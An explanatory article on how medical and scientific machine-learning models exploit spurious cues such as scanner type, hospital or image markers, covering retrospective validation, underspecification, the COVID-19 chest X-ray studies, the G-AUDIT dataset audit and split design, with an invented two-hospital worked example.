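# Spurious correlations in AI models validated on retrospective clinical and scientific data

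## Why a model can pass a retrospective test and fail in use

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the collected data but not under the conditions where the model is later used. The cue might be the type of scanner, the hospital, the laboratory that ran an assay, or a treatment a doctor had already given. A model that depends on such a cue can do very well on past cases and badly on new ones. This matters because the first evidence for a model in medicine, biology or chemistry is usually retrospective validation, a test on data gathered beforehand and without the model in use.

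*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders as names for this problem. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's small involuntary movements, and that it almost always failed when it could not see the questioner.

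Here, a shortcut is a spuriously correlated cue that the trained model actually uses. A confounder is a variable that makes the cue and the label (the answer the model has to predict) correlate by influencing both. A model encodes a cue if an analyst can read the cue from the model's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. It relies on the cue if changing the cue changes the prediction. Only reliance does harm, and a chest X-ray model can encode the scanner type without relying on it.

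### What a random test split measures

Developers begin with past cases, each consisting of an input x, such as an X-ray, and a label y, such as "sick" or "healthy". They split the cases at random into a training set and a test set. They adjust the model f to minimize the average of a penalty ℓ(f(x), y) over the training set, then measure how well the trained model does on the test set, which was not used in training.

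The common scores for a yes-or-no diagnosis are sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model classifies as sick, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. Both depend on the threshold the developers set for a positive answer. The AUC, which does not depend on that threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

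A random split is good at exposing a model that has merely memorised its training cases. Data leakage can inflate the test score by letting information that would be unavailable in real use into training or preprocessing, for instance when two X-rays of one patient land on opposite sides of the split. Even without leakage, training and test cases come from the same source, so any cue that predicts the label in that source raises the score on both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The contract does not cover distribution shift, a difference between the data developers built the model on and the data it meets in use. A good average can also conceal hidden stratification, which is poor performance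 in a subgroup that nobody labelled.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group decision rules by how well they generalise. Of the rules that fit the training cases, only some also fit a random test split, and fewer still keep working when the data change in some systematic way. They call rules that pass the random test but fail on the changed data shortcuts. Their examples include image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass behind them and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital. In a toy case, they trained a simple three-layer network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network had no trouble with new pictures in the same layout, but dropped to random guessing once location no longer matched the label. Classifying by shape,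 by location or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have passed the random test. Shape is the rule people want, but the training data don't distinguish it from the other two.

External validation tests a model on data from another hospital, laboratory or period, while internal validation uses held-out data from the model's own source. External validation is still uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large, broadly pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in 173 of them (24.5%). Most machine learning studies in medical imaging also neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues.

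### An invented example: two hospitals and a portable scanner

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. In Hospital A's records, half the patients have a certain disease. A real sign of the disease, say a shadow on the lung, is present in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Staff used a portable scanner for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and a fixed scanner for everyone else. The ward is a confounder because intensive-care patients are more likely both to have the disease and to be scanned in bed. Within each group, sick or healthy, the sign and the type of scanner are independent.

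By Bayes' rule, each finding multiplies the odds of disease by its frequency among the sick divided by its frequency among the healthy. The sign multiplies the odds by 4 when present (80/20) and divides them by 4 when absent. A portable scan multiplies them by 9 (90/10), and a fixed scan divides them by 9. The classes are balanced, so the starting odds are 1. A patient with a portable scan and no sign therefore has odds of 9/4, a probability of 69%, while a patient with the sign and a fixed scan has odds of 4/9, or 31%. When the two cues conflict, the best classifier for Hospital A must base its prediction on the scanner type.

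The table gives the numbers for 100 sick and 100 healthy patients at each of two hospitals, A and B. Hospital B uses its portable scanner for half of the sick patients and half of the healthy patients.

| Scanner and sign | Model's answer | Hospital A: sick / healthy | Hospital B: sick / healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, sign present | Sick | 72 / 2 | 40 / 10 |
| Portable, sign absent | Sick | 18 / 8 | 10 / 40 |
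| Fixed, sign present | Healthy | 8 / 18 | 40 / 10 |
| Fixed, sign absent | Healthy | 2 / 72 | 10 / 40 |

At Hospital A, the model that uses the scanner classifies 180 of 200 patients correctly. Its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 90%, and its AUC is about 0.95. A model that uses only the sign classifies 160 correctly (80%), with an AUC of 0.80. Anyone choosing between them based on this retrospective test would pick the model that uses the scanner.

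At Hospital B, that model's accuracy is 50% (100 of 200 patients), no better than a coin flip, and its AUC is 0.65. It also still gives a patient with a portable scan and no sign a probability of 69%, when the true figure there is 20%. The sign-only model still has an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.80.

The model that does better on the retrospective test can do worse in use, even if the link between scanner and sickness only weakens. If a hospital uses the portable scanner for a share *a* of its sick patients and a share 1 − *a* of its healthy ones, the scanner model's yes-or-no accuracy is *a*. If *a* drops from 90% to below 80%, the scanner model is less accurate than the sign-only model.

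More records from Hospital A would not help. With 1,000 test patients, the 95% confidence interval around the 90% accuracy is roughly 88% to 92%. With 100,000, it is 89.8% to 90.2%. The larger sample gives more precise estimates of the accuracy at Hospital A and of the ninefold ratio that causes the errors at Hospital B. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe that enlarging real datasets by some orders of magnitude does not remove shortcut opportunities, because the systematic biases grow along with the data.

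### Why training favours spurious cues

In the invented case, the model uses the scanner because the sign leaves some doubt about the label and the scanner removes part of it. A model that ignored the scanner would be ten points less accurate. But models also use spurious cues when the real feature fully determines the label, as an animal's shape determines whether it is a cow or a camel. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain this with two mechanisms.

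One reason is geometric. The max-margin classifier is the linear rule that separates two classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. In image data, separating more cases takes larger weights (Nagarajan and colleagues observed this and assumed it without explaining why it holds). Suppose the background agrees with the label in a majority of cases, such as cows on grass, and disagrees in a minority, such as cows on sand. A classifier that uses only shape needs weights of size W_all to separate every case. A classifier can instead use the background for the majority and shape only for the minority, which takes weights of size W_min. Because the minority is small, W_min is much smaller than W_all, so the max-margin classifier uses the background.

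Their theorem puts bounds on how much. Writing r for W_min/W_all, and coding the background as +1 or −1, the weight w on the background satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When exceptions are rare, r is close to 0 and w is at least about 1. Flipping the background then moves the output by about 2, which exceeds the margin of 1, so the classifier gets the case wrong. When the background barely correlates with the label, r is close to 1 and w has to shrink towards 0.

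The other mechanism is statistical and comes from gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the model's weights in small steps to reduce the current error. Early in training, all cases have about the same error, so they affect the weights about equally. The weight on the background therefore moves in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of cases whose background agrees with the label. This quantity is zero at p = 0.5 and 0.8 at p = 0.9. Later steps could undo this effect, but they get smaller as the error falls. Even in datasets where the max-margin rule, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap, would ignore the background, the background's influence relative to the real feature fades only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 therefore only halves that influence.

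To isolate the statistical effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took image sets in which a spurious feature had no correlation with the label, and duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but neural networks trained on the duplicated sets were still more vulnerable to later changes in the spurious feature. The proofs cover only linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, and the researchers expect further failure modes in deep networks on real data. In medicine, the simpler explanation probably accounts for much of the problem anyway, since few signs of disease are perfectly reliable.

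### Three ways the link breaks

In the scanner case, the collection process differs because the second hospital produces its images in another way. Labeling is also part of the collection process. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays where different groups of patients are diagnosed under different policies. A model trained in the ordinary way on this data learns to use group membership to reproduce those policies.

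Models often perform worse on data from a new source. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), networks that performed strongly on images from their own source performed consistently poorly on other collections, and the size of the loss depended more on the pair of datasets than on the architecture. The AUC fell much less than measures that count false alarms among the positive answers. The models typically kept their sensitivity but lost specificity. The invented scanner model would behave similarly at a hospital that owns only portable machines. It would call every patient sick, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, but its AUC would still be 0.80 because the sign alone would then rank the patients. This resemblance doesn't prove that the real networks used a shortcut, since differences in labels or image quality can also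 lower the scores.

The population can also differ while the equipment stays the same. If a dataset contains more sick men than sick women, sex is a useful cue on an X-ray, but it becomes useless or misleading where the disease is equally common in both. One group may also reach the hospital later in the course of the disease, so the same condition looks more severe in their images. These causes are hard to tell apart afterwards. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) examined data behind a claim that algorithms underdiagnose certain groups of patients. They found it plausible that the data contained three shifts together, in who the patients were, how common the diseases were, and how reliably doctors had labelled them. They argue that without knowing which of these shifts is at work, it is difficult even to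 establish whether the model is biased.

Finally, someone may act on the prediction, or act differently because a model is now available. An intervention is an action that changes a variable rather than just observing it, such as giving a treatment or altering an image. If Hospital A began scanning everyone in bed to get predictions sooner, the use of a portable scanner would no longer carry any information about disease, even though the patients and machines were the same. D'Amour and colleagues cite a real skin lesion classifier that relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. If doctors use the classifier to help make that judgement, we should not expect the ink to be there yet. Past treatment can leave a similar trace in the data, as when asthma appears to protect pneumonia patients because doctors had treated asthmatics more intensively.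 External validation on old records will not reveal a failure caused by acting on the model's output. Neither will a silent trial, in which a hospital runs the model on live cases without showing clinicians the output, because nobody acts on it.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on where and how people will use the model. If men have a higher risk of a disease for physiological reasons, sex may be a good predictor at the next hospital too. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data about how the records were created and what will be different when the model is used.

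### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call failures like the scanner model's structural. The rule that scores best on Hospital A's data must use the scanner, so every competent training run would end with the same defect. They focus on a different failure, underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Those models may behave differently elsewhere, and which one the developers get depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other chance elements of training.

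Even a simple epidemic model, with no neural network, can fit past data without settling what happens next. Early in an epidemic, case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference, so β = 0.5 with D = 5 gives the same growth rate, 0.3 a day, as β = 0.4 with D = 10. D'Amour and colleagues show two such pairs that fit the early counts identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart.

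"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe one particular behaviour, on medical models that had been trained several times and had similar ordinary test scores. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random initialisation at the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference remained significant in a test that allowed for the sample sizes (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration, the match between predicted risk and observed frequency, on every familiar camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. A parallel experiment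 with photographs of skin conditions gave weaker results, with variation beyond sampling noise for one of the four skin types tested.

Researchers built 1,000 genetic risk scores for pressure inside the eye from UK Biobank data. Many genetic variants are so highly correlated that a score needs only one from each cluster, and each score used a different selection. The scores did about equally well on British participants but varied far more on other participants, and a score's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a correlation of 0.135). Picking the best score on the retrospective test would have been close to picking at random for the new population.

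The kidney study is the most telling of the set because it changes the suspected cues directly. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the hospital records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Sicker patients tend to have blood tests at unusual hours and in smaller urgent panels, so hospital routine links the timing and selection of tests to risk. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three network types. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a precision-based scale. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests outside a basic panel. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions for largely different patients and moments. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge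 that neither cue is purely administrative, since kidney function itself varies over the day. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamp did just as well on the ordinary test. In the invented example, leaving out the scanner lowers accuracy at Hospital A by ten points, whereas here developers could have left out the suspect cue without lowering the retrospective score, but had no reason to do so based on that score.

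Random seeds also make it harder to tell which of two models is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated this effect for medical imaging by adding a variance term for each model's seed to the usual uncertainty about the difference in score. A bigger test set reduces the usual uncertainty but not the seed variance. If the standard deviation between seeds is one percentage point, a one-point lead leaves more than a 5% chance that the true order is the reverse, however large the test set, and only a lead of over three points is enough to be confident. That standard deviation comes from datasets of a few hundred cases, so it may be too high for large ones.

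D'Amour and colleagues conclude from their experiments with language models that a stress-test result applies only to the individual trained model, not to every model with the same architecture or training method. A hospital that receives a retrained version therefore has a new model to test, even if the code and data are unchanged.

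## Looking for spurious cues in how the data were collected

The easiest check is done before anyone trains a model. People who know where the records came from list every way the positive cases (usually the sick patients) reached the dataset differently from the negative ones. At the invented Hospital A, the list would include the portable scanner, and talking to the radiology staff would probably be enough to find it.

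| What may differ | How it can reveal the label | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Sicker patients go to a particular scanner | Share of positives for each device and software version |
| Site | A specialist centre supplies the positives, a general hospital the negatives | Share of positives at each site |
| Date | The negatives predate the disease, or the equipment changed midway | Share of positives by month |
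| Referral route | Positives come through the emergency department, negatives through routine screening | Department and reason for the examination |
| Clinicians' marks | Doctors add arrows, rulers or ink to suspicious cases | A random sample of raw inputs from each class, side by side |
| Traces of treatment | A chest drain is already in place when staff X-ray a collapsed lung | Whether treatment began before the input's time stamp |
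| Missing tests | Doctors order a test only when they suspect something | Share of missing values in each class |
| Labels taken from reports | The report's author knew the patient's history | Who assigned the label, and from what information |

Labels need as much scrutiny as inputs. If software extracts the label from a radiologist's report, the label records what the radiologist wrote, which may be based on the referral note, a blood test or an earlier image. The label can then correlate with how the patient was referred, even when the image shows no sign of the labelled condition.

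Some differences between groups are harmless or even expected. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, the mix of diagnoses in a test set may depend on the patients' age, but the mix of slide scanners should not. Someone with clinical knowledge therefore needs to review the list of differences.

### COVID-19 chest X-rays

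Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups built models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Images of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took the positives from one collection and the negatives from another. Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed these models about a year into the pandemic and found a lack of clinically viable ones. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason for this and lists patient positioning and text on the images as typical cues.

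In some datasets, the date alone could separate the classes. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes comparing 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 pre-pandemic X-rays of other pneumonias. Any change in equipment or image processing between the two periods would have distinguished the groups just as the disease did.

When a dataset takes all its positives from one source and all its negatives from another, every systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe this as close to worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. To measure the effect, they rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind from 112,120 negative X-rays from a single US hospital and 408 images from a public COVID-19 repository, which drew on figures in scientific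 papers and on websites. They also built a dataset that looked much better, with both classes from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negatives from one hospital and 1,596 positives from several hospitals in the same regional system.

DeGrave and colleagues trained the same type of image network on each dataset and tested it on both. They report that the network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset but only 0.76 on the Spanish one. The network trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 internally and 0.70 externally. The first network's margin over chance fell from 0.49 to 0.26, which fits their statement that half the predictive performance was lost. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, wrote that accuracy fell by half, but a model with half the accuracy would have been little better than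 chance.

The Spanish result is more worrying for anyone planning a study, because the two collections came from one region and one research team published both. A simple tabulation of the X-ray views would still have revealed a warning sign. Staff often use the AP view, in which the X-ray beam passes through the patient from front to back, for sicker patients. AP views made up 4.7% of the Spanish negatives and 58.1% of the positives. By the odds rule used for Hospital A, an AP view therefore multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about 12, more than the ninefold ratio for the invented portable scanner. In the first dataset, AP views were instead more common in the negative collection (40%) than in the COVID-19 repository (26%).

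To find out which cues the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positives and vice versa. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the side markers and the image borders.

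Saliency maps only suggest a cue, so the researchers edited some of the images by hand. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's estimated odds of a positive case for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Few of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect (p = 0.005). In another negative image, the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection. This multiplied the odds by about 600, although the predicted probability remained under 1%. These edits to individual images show that the model relied on the cues, but not how often the cues decided a case.

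DeGrave and colleagues also considered other reasons for the drop. They tried simpler models, which did no better on the external data. Images in scientific papers are likely to show obvious disease, while patients in Spain who tested positive by swab might have clear X-rays, so the researchers repeated the test counting only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop persisted. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, because half disappeared on external data and part of the rest could depend on cues that both datasets share, such as patient positioning. They inferred this without measuring how large that part was.

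Other groups found similar problems in COVIDx, a widely used public collection. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), three published models had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx test images but performed far worse on images from elsewhere. The models often focused on bones and soft tissue rather than the hazy patches in both lungs that are typical of COVID-19.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for such cues in the images themselves. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If a sharpness detective separates positives from negatives with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, sharpness is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of these, BIMCV,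 also supplied the positives in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. The two papers' findings are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues took their negatives from a different collection, and a sharpness detective would not react to side markers or shoulder position.

### Matching, and the cough recordings

If the confounders were recorded, matching can show how much of a model's score depends on them. The analyst pairs each positive case with a negative case that has the same confounder values, such as age, sex and site, and drops any case without a match. In the matched set, those variables no longer help predict the label.

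In Hospital A's invented records, only 10 healthy patients had a portable scan and only 10 sick patients had a fixed one. Matching sick and healthy patients on scanner type therefore gives 10 pairs for each type, or 40 of the 200 patients. Half of the sick and half of the healthy patients in this matched set had a portable scan, as at Hospital B, so on average the model that uses the scanner would be 50% accurate and the sign-only model 80%, the same as at Hospital B. The analyst can therefore predict the failure there without any of that hospital's data. But matching removes 160 patients, which widens the 95% confidence interval around the 80% from about 6 percentage points on either side to about 12.

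Coppock and colleagues examined models that detect COVID-19 from coughs and other recorded sounds. The AUC was much lower after they matched infected and uninfected participants on recorded confounders, including symptoms. If most infected volunteers feel ill and most uninfected ones feel well, a model can score highly by recognising people who sound ill, whatever the cause.

Infection causes symptoms, so matching on symptoms removes some of the infection's real effect on the voice along with the effect of recruitment. The matched AUC therefore measures only how much the recording adds to what the patient could report. That is a fair test for a screening tool, since asking about symptoms costs almost nothing.

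Matching also leaves unrecorded confounders in place. If infected volunteers used different phones from uninfected volunteers and nobody recorded the phone model, a set matched on age, sex and symptoms would still contain that cue.

### Ranking the recorded attributes with G-AUDIT

A hospital dataset may have dozens of recorded attributes, and it is hard to judge by eye which ones could become shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called G-AUDIT for ranking them. For each attribute, such as the scanner, it estimates how much information the attribute gives about the label (utility) and how well a network can predict the attribute from the input (detectability). A model usually receives only the input, so an attribute that leaves no trace there cannot become a shortcut, even if it is informative about the label.

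Utility is the mutual information between attribute and label:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no label that is positive with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the label is certain. Half of Hospital A's patients are sick, so H(Y) is 1. Once we know the scanner, the probability that a patient is sick is 90% or 10%, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The scanner's utility is therefore 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the real sign of disease. At Hospital B, the scanner's utility is 0. Drenkow and colleagues also normalise the measure and correct it for chance, because an attribute with many possible values will look informative by accident.

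Detectability is the mutual information MI(A;Â) between the true attribute A and a network's prediction of it, Â. Measuring it requires training this network but not the diagnostic model. The analyst divides the dataset into several parts, trains the network on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the input, and applies it to the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every case a prediction from a network that was not trained on it.

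However, a network can predict the attribute by detecting the disease. At Hospital A, a network that could detect only who was sick would identify the right scanner in 90% of cases, even if the scanner left no trace in the image. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks for each value of the label when the label affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray. They don't do this when the input affects the label, as a patient's condition affects whether they die, because splitting by outcome could create a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. For example, if wounds and disease are unrelated in the population but both can kill, then among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease.

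Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, the predecessor of G-AUDIT, showed why the precaution is necessary. They gave each image in a set of skin images a random tag for an artifact that did not exist, making the tag correlate with malignancy but leaving the images unchanged. Networks still predicted the tag well above chance. When the researchers calculated the information about the tag within each diagnosis, it was indistinguishable from zero. That calculation is worth doing even when separate networks are trained for the sick and the healthy. If the images contain no trace of the scanner, each network will predict the most common scanner in its own group, and if those scanners differ, the pooled predictions will again correlate with the diagnosis.

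Pavlak and colleagues then added artifacts to the images and varied how strongly each one correlated with malignancy, which gave 36 combinations. Their test flagged the artifact as visible in 32 of them, and the four it missed all involved very light image compression that barely affected the diagnostic models. Artifacts with higher utility lowered AUC more when the correlation was reversed, and among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally lowered it more. This is the best evidence that utility and detectability predict harm, although it comes from artificial cues in one skin-lesion dataset.

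Raw utility scores are hard to interpret, so G-AUDIT includes an optional calibration with a synthetic attribute. The analyst adds an obvious cue to every case, such as a watermark at a fixed position in an image or an extra column in a table. At first the cue matches the label exactly. The analyst then flips it in a growing share of randomly chosen cases, which lowers its utility, and trains a diagnostic model at each level. The analyst tests each model twice, once with the cue related to the label as in training and once with the cue always indicating the wrong label. The difference in AUC between the two tests is roughly the largest drop that a real attribute with the same utility could cause.

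### Skin lesions, medical notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to ISIC 2019, a public skin-lesion dataset with 25,331 training images, leaving out images with missing attributes. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
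| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size ranked above age, sex and skin colour, the attributes that bias audits usually examine. The researchers had resized and cropped all images to the same dimensions before training, but networks could still recover the original height and width. Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. In the earlier audit of HAM10000, a smaller skin-lesion dataset, Pavlak and colleagues also ranked the source of the image first, above skin tone, rulers and ink marks.

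In the calibration, a cue with a utility of only 0.05 lowered AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case, enough to make a good classifier mediocre. In a balanced dataset, a two-valued cue would have that utility if it agreed with the label in about 63% of cases. The worst-case estimate assumes that the cue is fully visible and points to the wrong label for every patient, so an ordinary change of camera should lower AUC by less.

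Drenkow and colleagues examined 5,201 excerpts from medical notes in which annotators had judged whether doctors used stigmatising language about a patient. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that used the specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because obstetrics and gynaecology saw only women and about 95% of the patients in paediatrics were Black.

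The intensive-care audit used 34,386 patient records with 40 features from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database. The task was to predict death from the first 24 hours of data. Among the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading, and treatments, including ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. Some attributes had enough utility to lower AUC by up to 0.2 in the worst case. The high detectability is unsurprising, because a missing temperature appears in the table as a placeholder value. Ventilation indicates how ill the patient is, and a hospital that ventilates by the same rules can use that information. But predictions based on it will be misleading if another hospital ventilates earlier, or if doctors want the prediction in order to decide whether to ventilate. G-AUDIT cannot determine whether using such an attribute is legitimate, and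 Drenkow and colleagues leave that decision to people with clinical expertise.

An audit also covers only recorded attributes. Few image collections record the style of the letters that mark left and right, which were among the cues DeGrave and colleagues found. G-AUDIT scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss two that reveal the label only in combination. It is of little use where each source supplied only one class, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, because the source never varies within a class and a network has nothing to predict. The source's utility is then at its maximum, which should be reason enough to collect different data.

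Even a complete audit of the data would measure only the risk that a model relies on a spurious cue, not whether it does. Drenkow and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the year almost perfectly from the internal features of a network they had trained to recognise malignant lesions. This shows that the network encoded the year, but not that it used the year to classify lesions. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes an audit that also tests the trained model, in this case software that predicts which proteins interact. Auditors compare the model's original score with its score on an independent dataset. If the score drops, they form a hypothesis about the cause, change the training data or the model to test it, and check whether performance changes as the hypothesis predicts.

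### Two instruments of the same model

The device can still be a cue when all the data come from one type of machine. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic scans of 295 people, about half with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off, which reveals blood supply and oxygen levels. The scans came from two instruments of the same commercial model. One had broken sensors and produced ring-shaped noise, while some of the other's sensors responded slightly too early.

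The researchers corrected these faults as well as they could, and the visible differences shrank considerably, but a network could still identify the instrument with an AUC of 1.0. Even patches of 3 by 3 millimetres were enough for an AUC of 0.98 when they contained all the wavelengths. The disease was much harder to recognise, with an AUC of about 0.77. A model may rely on a cue that is so much easier to learn than the disease, even when the cue predicts the label only weakly.

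To test this, Bender and colleagues trained models on subsets of the data in which instrument and disease correlated to different degrees. They measured the correlation with the coefficient φ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. A model trained at φ = −0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger correlation, but did steadily worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. It too often classified people measured on one instrument as sick and people measured on the other as healthy. A model trained at φ = 0 performed about equally well on all the test sets. When the correlation was complete, the models' predictions depended entirely on the instrument.

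The bias was already evident at a φ of 0.25 in either direction. In balanced data, this means that someone who knows the instrument can guess the diagnosis correctly in 62.5% of cases, a utility of just under 0.05. Year and image size had about the same utility in the skin audit, so Drenkow and colleagues were probably right not to dismiss them. The comparison is approximate because the photoacoustic disease task was unusually hard and the dataset was small. The two instruments were also different versions of the model, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

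Balancing the two instruments produced fair models, but like matching, it required Bender and colleagues to leave people out. With so few patients, this can make predictions noisier. The network's early layers still encoded the instrument, which did little harm to the diagnosis but could matter if someone reused those layers for another task.

It is better to balance the data while collecting them. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. The photoacoustic results suggest that each instrument should contribute both, too. Bender and colleagues add that a machine changes over time as its sensors wear out or its software is updated, so a study that scans all its patients before its healthy volunteers can introduce a device cue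 even if it uses only one machine.

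## Splitting the data so that the test resembles the intended use

The cases that developers hold back for testing determine what the test score means. The score estimates how well a model will do on new cases that resemble the training cases about as closely as the test cases do. If the test uses second recordings of the training patients, the score doesn't apply to new patients. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the data expected in clinical use.

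| How developers split the cases | Claim the score can support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random, case by case | The model works on further cases from the same patients, hospitals and period | None, if the cases are independent |
| By patient | It works on new patients at the same hospitals | Precision depends mostly on the number of patients, however many recordings each one supplied |
| By site | It works at other hospitals like those in the dataset | Precision depends heavily on the number of hospitals, and the classes may be uneven |
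| By date | It works on cases from a later period | The newest cases are unavailable for training, and there may be few of them to test on |
| By similarity | It works on proteins or molecules unlike those in the training set | Whole families leave the training set, and few independent families remain for the test |

Developers often use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. G-AUDIT uses it to measure detectability. Cross-validation works with most of the splits above if each part is built from whole patients, hospitals or families. Dated records need more care, because shuffling them before dividing them puts later cases in the training set and earlier ones in the test set.

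A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost in sample size. If a test set has n cases in groups of m, and the model's errors within a group correlate with coefficient ρ, the test is about as informative as one with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Take an invented test set of 100 patients with 10 recordings each and ρ = 0.5. The 1,000 recordings are worth about 182 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 80% widens from 2.5 percentage points on either side to about 6. With 20 hospitals of 500 patients each, even a ρ of 0.05 reduces 10,000 patients to the equivalent of 385. Splitting the recordings at random does not create more patients or hospitals.

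### How leakage differs from a shortcut

Data leakage makes a test invalid, but a model that relies on a shortcut can score well even on a test without leakage. One way to distinguish the two problems is to collect new cases from the same hospital and process each one exactly as staff would in real use. If the score drops sharply although nothing at the hospital has changed, the original test probably had leakage. If the score holds there but drops sharply at a hospital where some cue is no longer associated with the disease, the model probably relies on a shortcut.

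The invented scanner model relies on a shortcut even though its data has no leakage. Its 90% accuracy at Hospital A would hold for new patients and next year's patients, as long as staff kept using the portable scanner in the same way. Even a split by site would not expose the shortcut if every hospital in the dataset used portable scanners mainly for its sickest patients.

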